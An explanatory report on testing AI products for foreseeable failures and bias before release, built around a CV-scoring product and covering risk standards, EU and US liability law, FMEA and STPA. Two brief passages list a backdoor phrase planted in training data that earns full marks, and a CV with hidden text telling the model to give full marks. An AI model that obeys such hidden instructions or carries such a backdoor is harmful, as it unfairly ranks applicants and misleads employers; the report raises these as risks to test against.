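# Testing AI products for foreseeable failures and bias before release

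## What is tested before an AI product is released

Testing an AI product before release means finding out how it is likely to fail, and whom the failures would hurt, while the company can still change it. The product is built around a trained model, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Companies have tested ordinary software for decades, and many of their methods also work for AI, but some do not. In hiring, lending or medicine, the product's mistakes affect people who did not choose it.

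In this report, the *AI component* is the trained model, with its settings and prompts (the written instructions sent with each request), and it does one job within a larger product. The *product* is everything a company sells or puts to use: the component, the other software, the screens, the instructions and the people who operate it. The *developer* builds the product and releases it under its own name; the EU's AI Act calls this the "provider". A *supplier* provides a component that the developer builds into the product, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses the finished product in its own work.

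One example is a product that scores job applications. Its developer buys access from a supplier to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text. Employers, who are the deployers, upload the applications they receive. Software turns each CV into plain text, and the model compares it with the job description and returns a score from 0 to 100. The product sends the highest-scoring applications to a recruiter, and nobody reads the rest. The product handles one million applications a year, so a mistake that affects one in a thousand affects 1,000 applications a year.

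### The component, the product and the product in use

The developer can test the component by sending it the text of applications and comparing its scores with the judgement of experienced recruiters. It can test the product by uploading the kinds of files applicants send and following them through to the recruiter's list. It can also observe working recruiters using the product to fill vacancies on a deadline.

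Suppose the model ranks 2,000 clean text files almost exactly as a panel of recruiters does, so the component passes its test. But some applicants upload a scanned CV in two columns, and the software that extracts the text loses the right-hand column, which contains the work history. The model receives only half the CV and correctly gives it a low score. Testing more clean text files would never reveal this failure, but testing a few dozen real uploads probably would. Neither test would reveal that recruiters had begun to treat the score as final and stopped reading the CVs. People do defer to machines in this way. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) describes a staged fire emergency in which 37 of 42 people kept following a robot that was supposed to lead them to an exit, even though it passed obvious exits and got lost.

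A product can also be safe when its model makes mistakes. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around models, treats the model as an unreliable component and focuses on the system around it. A driverless train can be safe with an imperfect obstacle detector if a fence protects the track and the platform doors open only when a train is in the station. Scores on public benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, are therefore limited evidence about a product. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two well-known benchmarks for chat models measure what the model can do, which is not enough to decide whether to release an application.

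*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing: fixed prompts to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming (people trying to make the application fail), and field testing with people using it as they normally would. NIST (2025) published example scores on a ten-point scale where higher means riskier. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts, 2.88 under red teaming and 2.36 in the field, so a developer who used only the fixed prompts would have thought it much safer than it was. A meal planner scored higher on the fixed prompts (6.30) than under red teaming (3.39) or in the field (2.80).

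These numbers are rough. The travel planner was tested on only five fixed prompts and the meal planner on eight, and the red-team and field averages include the testers' own opinions, while the fixed-prompt averages do not. But the pattern is the same in the expert annotators' ratings alone (0.72 against 3.52 and 3.06 for the travel planner). The pilot tested finished applications at all three levels, so it doesn't show how a bare model would have scored.

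### Verification and validation

CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization, defines *verification* as confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets its specified requirements. *Validation* means checking whether it serves its purpose where it is used. NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a planned testing standard adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation.

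A product can pass verification and fail validation. If the specification of the job-scoring product requires only that it accept PDF files and return a score within ten seconds, the product with the lost columns meets the specification. It fails validation because employers bought it to find good candidates, and some good candidates scan their CVs.

A supplier can verify its model against its own specification but is badly placed to validate it for hiring. According to NIST, those who build a model understand it deeply but seldom learn how resellers and end users will apply it, while end users know their own needs but lack technical insight. The product's developer works between the two and has to gather both kinds of knowledge. It can do so through testing in the strict sense, a repeatable procedure that measures a defined characteristic, and through other methods such as interviews with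 recruiters.

### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers describe a chain that leads from a fault to harm. In CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a companion draft, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. The risk management draft places a *risk scenario* between the two, which can be understood as the sequence of events that brings a person into contact with the hazard. The framework defines *harm* as injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights. Including fundamental rights is new in safety engineering. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that ISO 14971, the older standard for medical devices, dealt with physical safety, and that developers of high-risk AI must now also assess discrimination and intrusions on privacy.

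In the job-scoring product, the hazard is text-extraction software that drops a column. The risk scenario begins when an applicant with ten years of relevant experience uploads a scan of her two-column CV. The software passes only half of it to the model, which returns a low score. The hazardous situation is that her application falls below the cut-off, so no recruiter will look at it. The harm is that she loses an interview she would otherwise have had. If older or disabled applicants send more scanned CVs than others do, the harm may include discrimination.

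A hazardous situation does not always end in harm. Outsourced Pharma (2021), explaining ISO 14971, gives the probability of harm as a product of two probabilities:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm, and their product, P, is the overall probability of harm. In an invented example, 2% of applications lose a column and fall below the cut-off as a result, and 10% of those applicants would otherwise have got an interview. P is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 2,000 lost interviews in a million applications. Separating P1 from P2 is useful because better extraction software lowers P1, while having a recruiter read some of the low-scoring applications lowers P2. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

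The labels are harder to apply when the fault lies in information, as it does here. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* notes that incorrect information on a display cannot injure anyone directly and is better seen as an element in a chain of causes, which is why many companies define hazards more narrowly than the standard does. One team might call the extraction software the hazard, and another the wrong score. The choice matters less if the team writes down the whole chain, because it can then add a test or a safeguard at any link.

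### Why a trained model resists ordinary software testing

A *test oracle* is whatever tells testers the right answer. Testers of a payroll program have one, but testers of language models mostly do not. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that language models' outputs are open-ended, several answers may be valid, small changes of context matter, and human judges may disagree about what is correct. For a product that scores applicants, a specification can require a number between 0 and 100 and forbid a change of font from altering the score, but it cannot list the right score for every person who might apply. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that suppliers of hosted models do not define a specification of behaviour that customers could test against either.

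The model's rules also come from data, so nobody can find them by reading the code. A model uses whatever correlations its training data contains. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of image models that mistook dogs in snow for wolves because photographs of wolves tend to have snow in them. Such mistakes cluster on particular inputs, so an average can hide them. An obstacle detector might be right 99.99% of the time and still miss wheelchair users every time. Ordinary bugs cluster too, but a programmer can usually find and fix the faulty line. Terragni notes that the cause of a model's mistake may lie among billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who bought the model from a supplier can often do little more than refine the prompt or filter the outputs.

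Scores can also vary between runs, so the same application may get a 71 and then a 66. Part of this variation is deliberate. Language models commonly choose each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable text. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) attributes the rest to other customers' requests in the same processing batch and to successive requests running on different chips. Strictly speaking, a model is a deterministic function, and the experiments in *Dating the Model* (2026) returned identical outputs across runs once the date in the model's hidden instructions stayed fixed. But customers of a hosted model usually cannot control batch size or hardware.

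In a 2025 study summarised in *PromptResponse* (2026), Atil and colleagues ran five models on eight tasks at settings meant to eliminate randomness, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. That was the largest variation they found, and better prompts might have reduced it, but it is enough to make test results hard to interpret. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this problem in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. A test can pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system, leaving the tester unsure whether the failure was a defect or chance.

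Finally, the supplier can change the model. A developer can keep an ordinary software library at one version and expect it to work the same way years later, but suppliers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general availability, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults that degraded its model Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, while the interface that customers' software calls stayed the same. One fault misrouted up to 16% of requests. In the researchers' own trial, a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one test the next day. They suspect an unannounced update, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness would explain the failure about as well.

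*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides firmer evidence, from 248,400 requests over 13 months in which models decided whether to invest in startups. Of four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available by the route the audit had used. The fourth was still available under the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. A test result for a hosted model therefore applies to the model as it was on the test date. A product that uses the model can pass its tests and later get worse even if nobody changes the product's code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats this danger as a separate category of risk.

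### Three meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error. A model that scores every applicant five points too high is biased in this sense, but the error is unfair to nobody if the product just advances the top-ranked applicants.

Bias can also mean unequal results between groups, whatever the cause. For example, a product might advance 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. Lost data columns could produce such a gap, and so could minimizing cost. Facchini cites work by Lambrecht and Tucker in which software that placed advertisements at the lowest cost showed a job advert to fewer women, without any intent to discriminate.

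In everyday speech, bias usually means prejudice, and a model can repeat the prejudice in the text or decisions it learned from. MITRE warns that an AI system can unintentionally replicate and encode values, often those of the people who build it. Facchini's audit kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, including those on successor models. People can disagree about whether this is snobbery or a reasonable reading of a CV, so after a test measures the difference, someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

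A developer's claim to have tested a product for bias is incomplete unless it names the kind of bias, because a product can be free of one kind and still have another. For example, a model that reproduces ten years of an employer's hiring decisions without error has no statistical bias when measured against those records, but it repeats every prejudice in them. AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* lists prEN 18283, a separate document on concepts and measures of bias that European standard-setters are drafting.

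### The order of the work

Under CEN's risk management draft, developers start with the product's intended purpose, as stated in their instructions and sales material, and the misuse they can reasonably foresee. They then identify hazards, estimate the risks, test the product, take measures to reduce the risks, and judge what risk remains. The draft requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. Methods also vary. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) starts from the observation that many parts of an evaluation have to fit the particular application.

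For the job-scoring product, the developer first establishes what it is legally expected to know about the risks of hiring software. It lists the failures it can foresee, such as lost columns, and sets its pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can lower them to fit. It then tests the component alone, where tests cost little and can be run thousands of times, and checks whether the scoring treats groups unequally or reinforces existing prejudice. Experts and recruiters then try the whole product, and the developer decides whether to launch. The developer usually has to repeat some of these steps. For example, if it rewrites the prompt to fix a failure the recruiters found, it has changed the component and must restart the component's tests.

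## What a developer is expected to know about a product's risks

Courts and regulators can hold a developer responsible for risks it never noticed, so it has to work out what it should know before it decides what to test. The law treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which lawyers call *constructive knowledge*. Laws differ on how thorough that inquiry must be.

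### Four states of knowledge

*Known risks* are those the developer has learned of from its own tests, from complaints or from its supplier. *Testable risks* are those it would have found by testing with reasonable care. *Research-level risks* can be found only with the most advanced science of the day. *Undiscoverable risks* cannot be found by any existing method.

In the job-scoring product, the lost columns are a testable risk until somebody uploads a few dozen real CVs and reads the extracted text, and a known risk after that. A research-level risk would be the model favouring CVs phrased the way it writes, if the only technique that can show this is one a university group published a month before launch. An undiscoverable risk would be a phrase that someone planted in the model's training text, which makes the model give full marks to any CV containing it, if no existing technique can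 find the phrase.

Risks move between these states while the product is on sale, usually towards being known. A risk's state also depends on how broadly one describes it. People in the field know that language models can repeat prejudice, but the developer has to test whether a particular model, with a particular prompt, marks down older applicants for warehouse jobs.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

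The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications. The European Commission's *Article 9* (2026), the Act's provision on risk management as amended to July 2026, describes a cycle that continues throughout the product's life. The developer identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the product as intended. It evaluates the risks that may arise from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It updates this assessment with what it learns once the product is in use, and takes measures against the risks it has identified.

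"Reasonably foreseeable" refers to what a developer could have foreseen, so Article 9 covers risks that testing could reveal as well as known ones. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter relying on the score alone when the instructions say to read every shortlisted CV. Read literally, the article requires measures only against risks that arise under the intended purpose, and mentions misuse only under evaluation. A developer would be unwise to rely on that gap, since Article 9 also requires the remaining risk of the whole system to be acceptable.

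Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or development, or by giving adequate technical information. No change to the scoring software will stop an employer from privately deciding never to interview anyone over 50. But if recruiters over-trust the score because the screen shows it in large green figures, the developer can redesign the screen. The developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, if extraction software fails to read both columns, the developer should fix it where feasible rather than just add a warning to the manual.

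The Act requires the developer to test the product before release, regardless of any tests it runs during development. The developer must define the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" for these tests beforehand, and they must suit the product's intended purpose (a later section explains how to calculate them). The tests have to show that the product performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. They also have to help the developer choose safety measures. A test run a week before launch, when there is no time to change anything, is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

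None of this binds the job-scoring developer yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to cover hiring software in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

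The Omnibus also changed what a developer can expect to learn from others. The developer of a high-risk product and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. A separate rule applies when someone turns another company's finished AI system into a high-risk one. The original company must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service may be enough to end that duty, leaving the new provider to find the failures itself.

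The Omnibus also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes a reason developers sometimes give for not testing for bias, which is that privacy law stops them from collecting the data they need. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also delete the sensitive data when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

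### The draft standard and the "state of the art"

Article 9 does not specify how hard a developer has to look before a risk counts as unforeseeable. CEN's draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, gives more detail but has no legal force. The draft went to CEN's national members for comment in May 2026, and its cover warns that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. Even the finished standard would be voluntary, but following it could give a product a *presumption of conformity*. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements it covers.

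The draft tells developers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when judging whether a product is fit for the market. It defines this as the "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A note adds that the term means what people currently and generally accept as good practice, and does not necessarily include the latest experimental research.

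Under that definition, the job-scoring developer would not have to use a technique that a university group published a month ago. This is a reasonable working rule, since many new techniques fail when others try them. Its weakness is that the standard then depends partly on the industry's own habits. If most developers of hiring software test only clean text files, a developer who does the same can point to common practice. But the definition also mentions the consolidated findings of science, so the developer would still have to explain why it ignored them.

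### Liability for defective products in the EU

Product liability law applies after harm has occurred, and it holds companies to a higher standard of knowledge. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. It explicitly counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

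Liability under the directive is without fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A developer that tested diligently still has to pay if a defect in its product causes damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large has a right to expect. Courts consider foreseeable use, including ordinary lapses of concentration, and a developer cannot avoid liability for an otherwise defective product by adding a long list of warnings.

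Proving a defect in a model with billions of parameters would defeat most claimants, so the directive helps them in two ways. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Courts also have to presume a defect in certain situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
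- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- Despite disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

A similar rule lets courts presume that the defect caused the damage. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. Once Article 9 applies, a developer that skipped pre-release tests may also face a presumption of defect if the court regards testing as a safety requirement meant to protect against that kind of damage.

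A developer is liable for defective components it builds into its product, including a model bought from a supplier. The injured person can seek full compensation from either the developer or the supplier, and the two can divide the cost between themselves afterwards. However, if the supplier was a small company when it released the software, the developer may have signed away its right to recover money from the supplier.

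The directive matters less for the job-scoring product, however, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A patient whose scan-reading software missed a tumour could sue under the directive, but an applicant who lost an interview because the job-scoring software dropped a column would have to sue under other laws.

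### When a defect counts as undiscoverable

The directive gives developers one defence based on the limits of knowledge, which lawyers call the *development risk defence*. A developer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge.

The 1985 law contained almost the same defence, which the European Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The UK had written the defence into its Consumer Protection Act in its own words, so that a producer escaped liability if a producer of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this wording turned liability without fault into liability for negligence, because it depended on how a reasonable producer behaves.

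The judges dismissed the Commission's case, mainly because it could point to no British judgment that had read the Act that way. They also explained the European defence. The test is the most advanced state of knowledge, not industry practice, and the law presumes that the producer was informed of it, whatever the producer actually knew. However, the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, and the judges left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised them, had given the example that a producer could hardly be expected to know of research by an academic in Manchuria who published only in Chinese in a local journal. *Commission v UK*, a summary by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), records the view that the Commission would have done better to wait until a British court had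 applied the Act.

A technique that a university group posts online in English is about as accessible as research can be. A company could therefore follow prEN 18228 fully, leave out the new technique because it is still experimental, and be liable under the directive for a defect that the technique would have revealed.

The new directive adopts the judges' reading and narrows the defence for software. Under its recitals, the relevant knowledge is whatever was available at any time while the product was in the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can update it. A developer that hosts its own product always keeps that control. A defect that nobody could have found at launch may become discoverable two years later, which would weaken or remove the defence. Member states can also withdraw the defence, either by keeping existing laws that do so or by passing new ones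 for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it.

It is hard to say what an undiscoverable defect in a language model would be, because nearly every failure can be found by sending the model the right input, but nobody can try every input. The nearest guide is an English case, *A and Others v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags did. The High Court rejected the defence that the defect was undiscoverable, holding that once producers know a risk exists, they cannot rely on being unable to find the faulty item. If EU courts reason in the same way, a developer could not excuse an invented fact in a medical summary by saying that nobody could have predicted that particular one, since the whole field knows that models invent facts. English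 judgments do not bind EU courts, so the point remains open. However, the European Union's recitals support the same reasoning, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

### The American rule: what reasonable testing would reveal

American product liability is mostly state law made by judges. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises it in *Restatements*, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under comment m to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), sellers must reasonably test a product before marketing it. The law treats them as knowing the risks that such testing would reveal, and how to avoid them.

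This standard covers only known and testable risks. A few states once went further and judged a manufacturer's warnings as if it had known everything that came out later. Massachusetts did so until 1998, when its highest court changed the rule in a case about breast implants. The court reasoned that the law exists to encourage conduct people are capable of, and nobody can warn of a risk that nobody could have known. A reasonableness standard can still be demanding. In 1984, New Jersey's supreme court held a drug manufacturer to the standard of an expert in its field, who would be expected to read the literature.

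The Restatement leaves some doubt about who has to prove what was foreseeable. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, notes that the main text does not address this, but that comment m comes close to putting the burden on the defendant. He adds that with durable goods the risk is almost always foreseeable. On his account, the dispute in a design case is usually over whether a different design would have removed enough risk to justify its cost. For the lost columns, the court would weigh the price of better extraction software against the harm it would have prevented.

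American courts have repeatedly refused to treat "failure to test" as a separate ground for suing. Bexis (2010) lists more than fifty such rulings. In most of them, the courts reasoned that companies test to find defects, so if a product has no defect, a missing test harmed nobody. Claimants have to show that the design was bad or the warning inadequate, and can then use the missing test as evidence of how that happened. Bexis was writing on a blog hostile to such claims, but the rulings come from many states and agree on this point.

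Courts are still deciding how far this law applies to AI. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, so defendants often argue that software is a service or a form of speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This early ruling did not decide whether the app was defective. *Benavides v. Tesla*, about a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot software, reached a jury in August 2025. Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road. The jury assigned two thirds of the blame to the driver and one third to Tesla, and awarded punitive damages against the company.

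| Risk | AI Act, Article 9 | EU product liability | Usual US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research-level | Probably not, if authorities follow the draft standard | Yes, if the knowledge was accessible | Only if a reasonable tester would have used the method |
| Undiscoverable | No | No, unless a member state has withdrawn the defence | No |

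### Employment law in California and Colorado

Lost interviews fall mainly under employment law, where California has made testing directly relevant. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), binding since October 2025, forbids employers to use an automated system that discriminates on a protected ground such as race, sex or age, subject to the usual defences. Courts may then consider evidence of anti-bias testing or the lack of it, including the quality, scope and recency of the tests, the results, and what the company did about them.

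Unlike New York City's bias audit law, the California rule does not require testing. But a company that has not tested goes to court without what would have been its best evidence. An old test may not help much either, because suppliers often change their models. Employers must also keep the system's data for four years, up from two for employment records under the previous rule, so a claimant's expert may be able to run the bias test that the company never ran.

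The rule can extend to the developer because it treats an employer's agents as employers. An agent is anyone who performs a function that employers traditionally perform, such as screening applicants, including through an automated system. A federal judge in California had already accepted a similar argument under federal law in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), where a rejected applicant sued the company that sold the screening software. That ruling, too, only allowed the claim to continue.

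A Colorado law passed in 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed the law, then repealed the duty in 2026 before it took effect.

The case for repeal is that "reasonable care" gives a small company little idea of how much testing is enough, and that a separate standard in every state would be expensive to follow. Governor Jared Polis raised some of these worries when he signed the law, and objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. The case against repeal is that ordinary discrimination law depends on victims coming forward, and an applicant ranked low by software rarely finds out why. The law would also have presumed that developers had taken reasonable care if they followed its steps, which included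 documenting how they had evaluated the system for discrimination. Repeal therefore removed a legal incentive to check for discrimination along with the burden of complying.

### Whether ignorance pays

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that developers badly need incentives to investigate and disclose the harms their AI systems can cause. Ordinary people cannot predict how an AI system will fail, because its fluent language leads them to expect human common sense. Developers are best placed to find out, given time and resources, but they have little incentive to investigate thoroughly or publish what they learn, and they benefit from not looking. Rane proposes making responsibility depend on how each party behaved given what it knew or could have learned. Developers would have a duty to investigate and disclose their systems' behaviour, and could improve their legal position by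 publishing independent tests on realistic uses.

According to one argument, familiar to company lawyers, a prudent company does not commission a test report because any failure it records could end up in front of a jury. A plaintiff could then use the report to show that the company knew about the failure, instead of having to argue that it should have known. That makes a claim easier to prove and can open the way to punitive damages.

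Constructive knowledge is the standard reply. If the law charges the developer with whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, then not testing leaves it just as liable, with a product that is still broken. The reply is right in principle, but its force depends on what claimants can prove. Suppose that a product has a serious defect, and that successful claims would cost the developer €2 million. With the developer's test report in hand, claimants would have a 90% chance of winning. Without a report they would have to reconstruct what a test would have found, and their chance falls to 40%. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the developer's expected bill is:

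- not testing: 0.4 × €2 million = €0.8 million
- testing and ignoring the result: 0.9 × €2 million = €1.8 million
- testing and fixing the defect: the cost of the fix

If the fix costs €200,000, testing is clearly better. If it costs €1.2 million, not testing is cheaper, and Rane's paradox holds. But if constructive knowledge works perfectly, claimants win just as often without the report, so not testing also costs €1.8 million and even the expensive fix is worth making. The figures are invented, but they show that not testing saves money only where fixes are expensive and missing tests are hard to reconstruct.

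American courts have sometimes made it hard for claimants to establish what missing tests would have shown. One of the rulings Bexis lists, from Kansas in 1980, required the claimant to show that better tests would have produced results strong enough to change the warning. In 1985 a California appeal court refused to presume that studies never carried out would have proved the claimant's case. Showing what a missing test would have found may be easier with AI, because an expert with access to the same model can run the test years later, but only until the supplier retires the model.

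Newer rules narrow the gap. California lets a court consider a developer's failure to test. The EU directive's presumption for withheld evidence does little against a developer with no records to withhold, but its presumption for technically complex cases does not depend on records. Refusing to test does not always protect a company from punitive damages either. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case against the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand, which had dismissed testing as a "complete waste of time". The court ruled that a jury could find wilful disregard for safety. The jury could also have found that the company already knew of the danger, so the ruling is weaker authority against a company that did not know.

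Rane's paradox therefore describes some situations fairly but is exaggerated as a general rule. Rane also grants that creators have an incentive to measure how their systems behave. Developers have commercial reasons to do so, since a job-scoring product that loses half of people's CVs will eventually lose customers. The incentive is weakest for harms that customers do not notice, such as discrimination against rejected applicants. It is hard to find out how often companies avoid testing for legal reasons, because there is no record of a test that nobody ran.

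### What this means for the job-scoring product

A developer that missed the lost columns would struggle to call the problem unforeseeable under any of these laws, because scanned CVs are common and the test is inexpensive. If older applicants send more scans, a rejected applicant in California could cite both that pattern and the developer's failure to test. If the developer does find the problem, the record of that finding could be used against it only if it launches anyway or leaves the fault in place.

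Bias in the model needs more care. A developer should already know that language models can treat groups differently, but not how this will show up in its own product. It therefore has to test its prompt on the kinds of jobs the product handles, and test again when the supplier changes the model.

Testing for the model's tendency to favor CVs that resemble its own writing would probably not be accepted practice at launch. But the product will stay on sale for years while tests now found only in research become routine, so someone at the company has to keep reading the research and adding to the test list. No test is available for the planted phrase, but the developer can limit the damage by having recruiters read a random sample of CVs from the top and bottom of the ranking. This safeguard works even if nobody knows why a score is wrong.

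## Listing the failures that can be foreseen

Before testing, the developer lists the ways its product could harm someone so that testers know what to look for. The list also matters legally, because a company will struggle to argue that a hazard was unforeseeable if a few hours of careful thought would have identified it.

### Purpose, people and misuse

The developer first writes down the product's intended purpose, following CEN's draft risk management standard. For the job-scoring product, this might read: "The product ranks applications in English for office and warehouse jobs by comparing them with the employer's job description. A recruiter reads every application above the cut-off before inviting anyone to an interview."

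Even this short statement assumes that employers write usable job descriptions and that applications below the cut-off will go unread. Sales material also helps define the intended use. If a brochure promises that employers can "stop reading CVs", relying on the score alone is an intended use, regardless of what is written in the manual.

Next, the developer lists the people involved. These include the recruiters and hiring managers who use the product, and the applicants, who never use it but have the most to lose. The list can be long even for a harmless product. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and named 20 kinds of people and organisations with a stake in it, including local businesses and the bodies that manage the trails.

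Foreseeable misuse can be deliberate or accidental, and under the draft it can also arise from interaction with other AI systems. For the job-scoring product, the developer might list:

- Recruiters rely on the score without reading the application.
- An employer uses the product to decide which staff to make redundant.
- A hiring manager enters a one-line job description.
- An applicant hides text in a CV that tells the model to give full marks.
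- Applicants write their CVs with a chatbot, and the scoring model favours that style.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s to work out how each part of a product could fail. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The team lists what each part does and the ways it could go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, it records the effect, the cause and how someone would notice the failure. It then scores from 1 to 10 how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is and how hard the failure is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

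Thinking of failure modes is the hard part. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends borrowing guidewords from a related method called HAZOP, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "reverse" and "late", and trying each one on each part. "Part of" suggests the lost columns, where the extraction software passes on only part of the CV. "Reverse" suggests a list that puts the weakest applicants at the top. For the model, "gives a wrong score" is too vague, so the team should list the different ways a score can be wrong.

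Part of the resulting table might look like this, with invented scores for severity (S), likelihood (L) and difficulty of detection (D):

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | S | L | D | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Drops a column of a scanned CV | Work history missing, low score | Unusual layout | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Model | Scores the same CV differently each time | Chance decides who is seen | Random variation | 5 | 8 | 5 | 200 |
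| Score reader | Records "8 out of 10" as 8 out of 100 | Strong applicant near the bottom | Model ignores the requested format | 7 | 2 | 6 | 84 |
| Ranked list | Puts the lowest scores first | Recruiter sees the weakest applicants | Programming error | 8 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from what people could lose and works backwards. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people in it, and looks for decisions that could be unsafe even when every part works.

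The team first lists losses, such as a qualified applicant missing out on an interview. It then lists hazards, which in STPA are system states that can lead to a loss. One hazard is that the product scores applicants for the same job by different standards. The team inverts this hazard to get a safety requirement, which is that the product must score all applicants for a vacancy against the same job description.

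The team then draws a diagram of who controls what. The hiring manager controls the product by writing the job description and setting the cut-off. The recruiter controls who gets an interview. Feedback should flow the other way, but the diagram already shows that nobody hears about good applicants who fell below the cut-off, so nobody can tell when it is too high.

The diagram should show who has control in practice. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analysed a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Officially, it only advises doctors, but when a hospital requires them to use it, the system in effect controls their decisions. Similarly, a recruiter using the job-scoring product makes the final choice, but only among the applications that the product passes on.

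For each control action, the team asks whether it could be unsafe to take it, not to take it, or to take it at the wrong time. Suppose the action is changing the job description:

- **Taken:** the manager adds a degree requirement that the job doesn't need, and the product marks down good applicants without one.
- **Not taken:** the job no longer requires a driving licence, but nobody updates the description.
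- **Taken too late:** the manager edits the description after the product has scored 300 of 500 applications.

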